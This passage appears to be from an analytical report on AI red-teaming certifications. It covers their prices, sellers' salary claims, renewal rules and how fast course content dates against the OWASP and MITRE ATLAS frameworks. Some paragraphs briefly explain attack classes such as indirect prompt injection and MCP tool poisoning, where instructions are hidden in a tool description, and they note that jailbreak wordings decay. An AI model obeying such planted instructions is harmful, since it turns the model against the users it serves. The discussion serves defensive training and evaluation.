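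Some of a certification's value goes to the employer rather than the holder. A consulting company may need certified staff to win a contract with an insurer. If it pays for the exam and keeps the extra revenue, its managers will rate the certification highly even though the tester's salary stays the same.

### Demand for AI skills

ISC2's latest annual workforce study, announced in December 2025, surveyed 16,029 security professionals (ISC2, 2025). AI was their most pressing skills need at 41%, followed by cloud security at 36%, according to a summary from MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority. A year earlier, AI was at the bottom of the list of skills hiring managers wanted, at 24%, while 37% of other managers considered it one of the skills most in demand for career advancement (Poremba, 2025). The questions and groups differ, so the increase from 24% to 41% is not an exact measure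 of growth.

"AI skills" covers far more than testing here, as it does in the job advertisements. A need for skills also does not guarantee a job, since 36% of respondents in the 2025 study reported budget cuts and 24% reported layoffs.

In May 2026, a smaller survey by ISC2 (2026) found that 62% of 856 professionals who use AI at work did not believe it had reduced the need for foundational security skills. This favours courses that build on conventional testing. The outlook for beginners was less clear, because 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, 53% said it was creating new entry-level opportunities, and at least 9% said both.

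Employers also seem to want experience that a short course can't supply. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that senior roles grew by 65% and junior ones by only 5.9%. In a Cisco survey described in the same article, 49% of employers struggled to find junior candidates with hands-on experience with AI agents, more than for any other quality. A beginner may therefore benefit more from building and attacking an agent than from earning a second certificate.

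Career paths in the field remain unsettled. In October 2026, ISC2 formed a coalition to map the future of AI security jobs (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*).

### What the certifications cost

The table gives US list prices. A dash means the seller's page does not list the cost. The SecAI+ price comes from the reseller CyberKraft's *CompTIA SecAI+ Exam Voucher and Retake*. The CAISP price comes from Kumar's *CAISP vs. COASP*, a comparison published by Practical DevSecOps, which owns the CAISP.

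| Credential | Price | What it includes | Retake | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAI and OSAI+ (OffSec) | $1,749 | Course, 90 days of labs, one exam attempt | Available to buy | None for OSAI; $145 a year for OSAI+, plus further training or an exam |
| COASP (EC-Council) | From $1,699 | On-demand course and exam | — | — |
| CAISP (Practical DevSecOps) | $1,099 | Three years of course access, 60 days of labs, one exam attempt | Separate fee | None |
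| SecAI+ (CyberKraft) | $357 | Exam voucher only | One included | — |

Hack The Box works differently. Hack The Box includes both the learning path and the COAE exam voucher in its Silver Annual subscription.

Prices for the same credential can vary. The training company Fast Lane sells a year of e-learning for EC-Council's COASP for $2,199, $500 more than EC-Council's own starting price. In late November 2026, OffSec's *Pricing* listed a course and exam at a sale price of $1,499, but OffSec had excluded the OSAI from the same discount in an earlier sale, so buyers may need to check whether a discount covers the credential they want.

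OffSec also sells a one-year subscription for $2,749 that includes two exam attempts. OffSec charges $249 for a retake of its OSCP+ exam. If an OSAI retake costs the same, the basic package with one retake comes to $1,998, or $751 less than the subscription. The subscription is therefore an expensive way to get a second exam attempt. It makes more sense for someone who needs the extra nine months of lab access, although buyers of the basic package can extend their access by 30 days at a time.

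Candidates who pass receive the OSAI, which is permanent, and the OSAI+, which expires after three years unless the holder maintains it. Maintenance costs $145 a year, or $435 over three years. According to OffSec, one fee covers all of a person's expiring OffSec certifications, so a tester who already pays to maintain an OSCP+ can maintain the OSAI+ at no extra cost. OffSec's *Train, certify & advance your career with hands-on learning* lists a fuller membership with practice labs at $299 a year.

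To renew the credential, OffSec's renewal handbook requires holders to pay the fee and either earn 120 credits of further training over three years or pass the same exam or a higher one. Holders can instead take a $799 recertification exam, which replaces both the credits and the annual fees. OffSec wrote the handbook before adding the OSAI+ to the scheme, so the details for AI testers may differ. Holders who let the plus sign lapse keep the OSAI.

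For many people, the time spent studying will be worth more than the exam fee. At a salary of $120,000 a year, or about $58 an hour, the 50 to 100 hours of OffSec's course are worth roughly $2,900 to $5,800.

### What sellers claim about pay

Kumar claims that AI security engineers with the CAISP earn $175,689 to $213,882, compared with $110,000 to $120,000 for uncertified people in similar roles. The midpoint of the first range is 69% higher than the midpoint of the second. Kumar does not say how many people the figures cover, where they live, how experienced they are or who collected the data.

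Other figures in the same article make the claim harder to believe. Kumar puts pay for AI security roles in general at $152,000 to $289,000. The supposed CAISP salaries fall within that range, so they could be normal pay for the job. The lower range may be pay for more junior or more conventional work.

Kumar also reports that people get a 15–20% pay increase when they move into AI security with a CAISP. For a 20% increase to bring someone to $175,689, they would have to start on about $146,000, well above Kumar's range for uncertified staff. Even the 15–20% figure combines the effect of the certificate with the effect of changing jobs.

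In the IANS survey, people with advanced degrees earned 10–13% more, and those with at least eight years' experience earned 4–15% more, depending on seniority. Someone with both advantages at the top of each range would earn about 30% more if the two effects multiplied (1.13 × 1.15 ≈ 1.30). A six-hour exam is unlikely to raise pay by more than twice that much.

*Advanced AI Red Teaming Training*, from the reseller Applied Technology Academy, listed an average salary of $140,895 beside the OSAI+ credential in April 2026, about three months before the first exam date. Nobody held the OSAI+ yet, so the figure cannot be what holders earn. It may be an average for penetration testers or a related job.

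### How a useless certificate can appear to raise pay

Even accurate salary data can mislead if certificate holders are more senior than other people. Suppose senior testers earn $200,000 and juniors earn $120,000, whether or not they have a particular certificate. Among holders, 80% are senior. Among everyone else, 20% are. Average pay for holders is:

(0.8 × $200,000) + (0.2 × $120,000) = $184,000

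For everyone else it is:

(0.2 × $200,000) + (0.8 × $120,000) = $136,000

People who hold the certificate earn $48,000 more on average than people who don't, although the certificate doesn't raise anyone's pay. A company selling it could truthfully advertise that holders earn 35% more.

This pattern is plausible for the AI exams. Several providers recommend or require security experience, and employers are more likely to pay the fee for senior staff. Location could create a similar false effect if more holders lived where salaries are high.

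Comparing seniors with seniors and juniors with juniors corrects for this. In the example, the $48,000 difference then disappears. If the certificate added $5,000 to pay, that comparison would show a $5,000 difference, while the overall averages would differ by $53,000.

Comparing pay among people at the same level can hide a benefit of certification. Suppose a junior tester earns the certificate and gets promoted because of it. Their pay rises by $80,000 to match that of other seniors, so the comparison shows no effect. This could well happen, since 43% of organisations in the SANS and GIAC survey said certifications matter for promotions.

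### Comparisons that would show a real effect

To estimate how a certificate affects pay, researchers could match testers who have the same job level, experience, location and salary before any of them takes the exam. Two years later, they would compare the pay of those who earned the certificate with the pay of those who didn't. A promotion would count as part of the benefit. But those who chose to take the exam might still be more ambitious than the rest.

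A certifier could remove that difference by offering free places to randomly chosen applicants. Researchers would then compare everyone who was offered a place with everyone who wasn't. They would include people who failed the exam, because leaving them out would make the group offered places look more skilled than it was.

The study would have to be fairly large. Over three years, the OSAI+ costs $2,184 in list price and annual fees, and 100 hours of study, valued at the hourly pay of the person earning $120,000, adds about $5,800. Pay averaging about 2% higher over those three years would roughly cover the total, before tax. But individual pay changes vary widely for other reasons. If their standard deviation were ten percentage points, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. A certificate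 could therefore be worth buying even if its effect on pay is too small for a casual survey to detect.

Researchers could measure a certificate's effect on hiring alone by sending employers pairs of similar fictitious applications, one with the certificate and one without, and comparing how many interview invitations each version gets. Both should list the same skills so that software searching for keywords treats them alike.

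## How quickly the content goes out of date

Employers may rely on a certificate for years after its holder passed the exam, so it matters how long the knowledge stays useful. Judging by dated versions of syllabuses and public frameworks, the main categories of attack have lasted well so far, but protocols and product names have changed quickly.

### Two versions of the SEC536 syllabus

SANS revised the outline of its SEC536 course between May and November 2026. In May, Nethercott and Douglas listed an early trial (alpha) version with two days of teaching and 10 labs. By late November, the course had three days and 15 full labs.

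| Change | Labs |
|---|---|
| New | Poisoning of memory and context; timing side channels; model theft; exploiting a sycophantic model; stored cross-site scripting through a chat window |
| In a later section than before | Jailbreaks and weight theft; alignment issues; agents; MCP servers |
| In the same section as before | AI assistants; reconnaissance; prompt injection; computer vision; architecture flaws; mass assignment |
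| Gone | None |

The summary of what students learn lost some specific examples between May and November. The May version mentioned defeating facial recognition and attacking MCP servers through SQL injection, while the November version uses broader phrases, such as evading computer vision systems. The labs may still contain the old examples.

These changes seem to have completed an unfinished course rather than replaced obsolete material. None of the five new labs depends on a technology that appeared during those six months. The May topic list already included side channels, though they had no lab, and stored cross-site scripting is much older than chatbots. Six months is also too short to show how a finished syllabus ages.

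The related exam, GAIPT, may need fewer visible revisions because its objectives are general. GIAC expects candidates to be familiar with "popular prompt injection techniques", so it can replace old questions without changing the objective. But candidates can't tell from the objectives which techniques the exam currently covers.

### How long the courses took to build

Hack The Box opened its AI Red Teamer path in January 2025 and planned to add the remaining modules over the following months. *The complete list of Q1 2025 releases and updates* (katemous, 2025) lists nine planned topics and three AI modules released in the first quarter, including one on prompt injection. *Full AI Red Teamer Job Role Path now available*, posted on Hack The Box's blog on 7 January 2026, lists all 12 modules of the finished path.

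Hack The Box changed the plan during that year. The plan had a single topic called "Model Attacks", whereas the finished path has three modules on evasion alone. Supply-chain attacks also had their own topic, but Hack The Box now covers them within other modules. The planned topic on deployment probably became the module on applications and systems, which includes the detailed introduction to MCP. MCP had been public for only about two months when the path opened, so Hack The Box may have benefited from writing that module later.

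When a course is released gradually, its oldest material can age before anyone takes the exam. The prompt injection module was at least a year old when Hack The Box launched the COAE in April 2026. Hack The Box's *Certificate Validation* says the company constantly updates its labs and modules, but does not list the changes.

OffSec wrote its course later and gave more space to recent protocols. Two of the 11 modules it lists for AI-300 have protocols in their titles. The protocols are MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 to let agents built by different companies communicate. When OffSec launched the course on 31 March 2026, MCP was 16 months old and A2A was less than a year old.

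Those two modules make up 18% of the course's module list. In SEC536, one lab in 15 (7%) is about MCP. These shares are only a rough guide to how much of a course is new, because a title doesn't always show whether the material is new. For example, an attacker who impersonates an agent takes advantage of a system that doesn't check who sent a message, a weakness computer systems had long before A2A. A tester who understood it in 2023 would already know why the check matters but would still have to learn how A2A identifies agents.

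### Revisions to the public frameworks

Course designers use the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and MITRE ATLAS to decide what to cover. Both have changed since the first courses appeared.

| Date | Version | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | OWASP list, version 1.1 | Ten categories, including insecure plugin design, overreliance and model theft |
| November 2024 | OWASP list, 2025 edition | New categories for leaked system prompts and for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings |
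| September 2025 | ATLAS 5.0.0 | 15 tactics, 66 techniques |
| November 2025 | ATLAS 5.1.0 | 16 tactics, 84 techniques |
| December 2025 | OWASP list for agentic applications | A separate top ten for AI agents |
| May 2026 | ATLAS 2026.05 | 16 tactics, 101 techniques |
| August 2026 | OWASP list, 2026 edition | The same ten categories, eight of them in new positions |

Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* gives the dates of the first two OWASP versions in the table. Three of the 2023 categories are no longer separate categories in the 2025 edition. According to Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security*, OWASP moved parts of insecure plugin design into excessive agency, parts of overreliance into misinformation, and model theft into unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of a model's resources).

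OWASP (2025) then published the separate list for agents on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work. OWASP had already expanded the entry on excessive agency in the 2025 edition of the general list because developers were giving models more autonomy.

The latest edition of the general list, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August, changed the order more than the subjects. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. OWASP also widened the category on leaked system prompts and renamed it "hidden context exposure". It now covers anything the application gives the model that users aren't supposed to see, such as tool descriptions. Prompt injection is still first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

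This continuity is more convincing because OWASP checked its contributors' opinions against thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, calls the result "more evolution than revolution", although he works for Akamai, which sells protection against these risks and might be expected to emphasise what is new. He does say that hidden context exposure has become more prominent, and Akamai is preparing to release a detector for it. That category has become broader but fell from seventh to eighth in the list.

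A fall in the ranking doesn't make a subject obsolete. Improper output handling dropped to tenth place in 2026, but the new SANS lab on stored cross-site scripting gives students practice with it.

ATLAS has grown much faster. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) records 66 techniques in version 5.0.0, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports 84 two months later. By May 2026, the total in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* was 101, an increase of 53% in about eight months:

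(101 − 66) ÷ 66 ≈ 0.53

A third of today's techniques were added after September 2025, but some of that growth probably reflects better record-keeping rather than techniques new to attackers. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes new ways of submitting material that make it easier for outsiders to propose techniques. The number of tactics, which are attackers' broader goals, rose by only one.

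Course designers also don't need to add every new entry. Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has labelled each technique by the strength of the evidence for its use. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, which is a weaker reason to build a lab for it than use in a real attack. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* recommends citing the release version when giving the number of techniques. Testers could do the same when they use ATLAS labels in a report, so that a client reading it a year later knows which version of the catalogue they used.

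In November 2026, the outline for Practical DevSecOps' CAISP course still used the 2023 categories in its chapter on the OWASP list, two years after OWASP had replaced them. It also lists 14 ATLAS tactics, two fewer than the current version, and uses old names for two of them.

The old categories still cover most of the subjects in the 2026 list, because OWASP merged more categories than it discarded. The outline's larger gaps are in newer technology: it has no topic on attacking embeddings, doesn't mention MCP, and covers agents mostly in two exercises at the end of the last chapter. The company may teach newer material than its outline suggests, but buyers would have to ask the company.

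### Which knowledge lasts

Exact jailbreak wordings probably go out of date fastest. Developers can train a new model to refuse a prompt that worked on the previous one, or add a filter that recognises it, so a success rate means little without the model's name and the test date. Nethercott and Douglas give neither for the jailbreak success rates they promise to teach. No provider appears to publish success rates for the same attacks on successive models, which would be the best evidence of how quickly this material goes out of date.

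A technique can still be useful after its success rate falls, because attackers can keep trying. If a prompt that worked 40% of the time on one model works only 4% of the time on its replacement, it still has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A course should therefore teach students to measure an old technique's success rate again before discarding it.

Product names and tool versions also date quickly. The November version of the SEC536 syllabus lists Ollama, which runs models, and MLflow, which developers use to track them. Practical DevSecOps lists WormGPT and FraudGPT, two criminal chatbots that attracted attention in 2023. If the insurer stopped using MLflow, a student's knowledge of its commands would be of little use there, but the habit of looking for internal servers that don't require a login would still apply to whatever replaced it.

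Classes of attack last longer because they depend on how systems work. A better model may follow planted instructions less often, but indirect prompt injection will remain possible as long as models can't reliably separate instructions from data.

New technology mostly gives attackers new places to plant malicious instructions. In MCP tool poisoning, the attacker hides them in the description of a tool that the model can call. The insurer's chatbot would read that description much as it reads a receipt. A student who understood the receipt attack could work out the risk from tool descriptions, though a course would still have to explain where MCP puts them. If developers ever found a way to stop models from following planted instructions, much of this material would be out of date.

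Principles that don't depend on a particular model stay useful longest. One is the trust boundary, the point where information passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. In the insurer's system, a customer's receipt crosses a trust boundary when the chatbot reads it, and the chatbot's request crosses another when it reaches the claims database. A tester can look for missing checks at both points whichever model the insurer rents. Some techniques last too, and courses in 2026 still teach FGSM, a gradient-based attack from a 2014 paper. Testers will also still need to write clear reports for their clients.

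But the most durable knowledge is not always the most useful. The calculus behind FGSM will still be correct in 20 years, but it may never help someone who tests only rented chatbots. A tester with a week to examine the insurer's agent also needs to know how today's protocols and tools work. If a course taught only lasting principles, the tester would have to learn these during the week the client is paying for.

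### Labs that keep an old model running

Lab designers have to decide whether to update the model that learners attack. If they keep the original, the published solution still works, every learner faces the same problem, and instructors can compare results from year to year. But newer models resist the same prompts more often. After two years, learners may still solve the lab on their first attempt with a method that rarely works on a client's system, and become overconfident in it.

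SEC536 students keep a virtual machine with 21 exercises, which SANS advertises as a way to continue practising as new techniques emerge. The machine suits repeated practice, but its targets will not change unless SANS supplies a new copy or students alter them.

SANS does not say on the course page where the models in these labs run. It recommends a computer with 16 GB of memory and does not ask for a graphics card. A model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, take up about 1 GB per billion when stored at one byte each. A model running entirely in 16 GB at that precision would therefore have fewer than 16 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the models behind most commercial chatbots. If the labs connect to a hosted model instead, they could stop working when the supplier retires it.

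Old labs remain useful when the lesson doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a lab contains a 2026 copy of the insurer's chatbot. By 2029, the prompt that tricks it may no longer work on current models, but learners could still discover that the chatbot uses one database account for every customer or can issue refunds without human approval. These faults would be just as serious with a newer model.

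Course designers could keep the old model for the first attempt, then have learners repeat the attack on a current one and record both success rates. Learners would start with a problem that has a known solution, then see evidence of how much the target has changed. The provider would have to pay for the second model and check regularly that the exercise still made sense.

### Expiry dates and renewal rules

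Certifiers take very different views of how long a pass should count.

| Credential | Valid for | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| OSAI (OffSec) | Life | None |
| OSAI+ (OffSec) | Three years | Training credits or an exam |
| GAIPT (GIAC) | Four years, if GIAC's usual rules apply | 36 credits or the exam again, plus a fee |
| SecAI+ (CompTIA) | Three years | Several routes, including credits without an exam |
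| COAE (Hack The Box) | Life | None |
| CAISP (Practical DevSecOps) | Life | None |

OffSec offers the OSAI, which doesn't expire, and the OSAI+, which expires after three years unless renewed. Both show that the holder passed the exam, but an OSAI+ that is still valid after three years also shows that the holder has met the renewal requirements.

CompTIA expects to retire the SecAI+ exam about three years after its launch, or around February 2029. It says each certificate expires three years after the holder earned it. Someone who passed in January 2029 would therefore hold a certificate until January 2032, almost six years after the exam's launch.

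A certificate holder could renew with credits and never take a newer version of the exam. CompTIA's *Certification Renewal Policy* requires anyone who lets a certificate expire to pass the latest version to regain it. Someone who did so would have shown more current knowledge than someone who renewed on time with credits.

### Whether credits test new knowledge

Renewing a certification with credits shows that the holder has taken part in professional activities since the exam. It doesn't usually test what they learned, and the activities don't have to be about AI.

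GIAC requires 36 credits over four years. SEC536 lasts 18 hours and earns 18 credits, so a credit represents roughly an hour. GIAC's *CPE Information* allows up to 18 credits from industry conferences, 12 from work experience and 12 from community activities such as watching SANS webcasts. A GAIPT holder could earn all 36 from these three sources without taking a test or attacking an AI system.

OffSec requires 120 credits over three years, or 40 a year on average, which is more than four times GIAC's rate. But it gives one credit per hour of webinars and accepts up to 40 webinar credits a year, so a holder can earn all 120 from webinars. Staff check that the activity is relevant and that the holder attended, but not what the holder remembers. The handbook's examples include a module on starting a career in cybersecurity, which may count towards renewing the OSCP+. OffSec has since added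 the OSAI+ to its list of expiring certifications, and could require activities more relevant to AI.

Some ways to renew a certification require substantial work. OffSec gives 40 credits for a course only if the holder completes 80% of the lab exercises, and 20 for designing a practice machine that it accepts. GIAC accepts new certifications and published technical work. A tester who renewed an OSAI+ by completing three demanding courses would have learned far more than one who watched 120 hours of webinars, but both would hold the same credential. Employers can ask for the list of activities to see how a tester renewed.

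GIAC's renewal guide quotes a state government security officer who says her certification and its required training keep her current. The requirement may well prompt people to study when they otherwise wouldn't. It also brings in money, since GIAC charges a renewal fee and holders can earn all 36 required credits from courses SANS sells.

Retaking the exam is stronger evidence, but it tests new knowledge only if the certifier has updated the exam. Otherwise it shows what the holder still remembers. Frostguardsec's *On the updates OSCP certification* questions whether anyone with three years' experience would benefit from paying $799 to renew an OSCP+ instead of earning another certification. It argues that renewing OffSec's more advanced OSEP is easier to justify, because people can easily forget specialist knowledge they rarely use.

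The case for retaking the exam is stronger for AI certifications than for the OSCP+, because AI testers may have forgotten some of the older material and may never have learned some of the newer material. Certifiers could test only the newer material. For example, someone renewing an OSAI+ in 2029 could spend a few hours attacking a system built on a protocol released since they passed. This would cost OffSec more than counting credits, but it would be much better evidence that the holder had kept up.

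### The case for certifying foundations

Certifiers that sell permanent credentials can reasonably argue that a certification can show that someone understands the foundations, and that its holder can learn new techniques at work, as other professionals do. On this view, an exam need not keep up with every jailbreak, and an expiry date mainly adds fees.

Some evidence supports this reply. OWASP kept all ten of its categories in 2026, SANS kept all ten of its original labs, and many attacks on new protocols rely on old mistakes. A tester who understood trust boundaries and indirect injection well in 2023 had a good basis for learning to attack MCP.

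However, the reply works only if the exam requires that understanding. If someone passed by memorising prompts or copying lab commands, little of what they learned will still apply when the prompts and tools change. Permanent credentials can also become ambiguous. If Hack The Box updates its modules and exam as often as it says, a COAE earned in 2026 may certify different knowledge from one earned in 2029. CompTIA reduces this problem by giving its exam a version number.

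The CAISP outline was already out of date when a buyer read it in November 2026. An expiry date would not fix this, because it limits how long a certificate is valid but does not make the provider revise the course. Buyers can check whether a course is up to date by looking in its outline for MCP, agents and the current OWASP categories.

Employers can test the argument about foundations. In 2029, they could give someone certified in 2026 the documentation for an unfamiliar protocol and ask where that person would start an attack. Someone with solid foundations should be able to identify the protocol's trust assumptions and any checks that might be missing.
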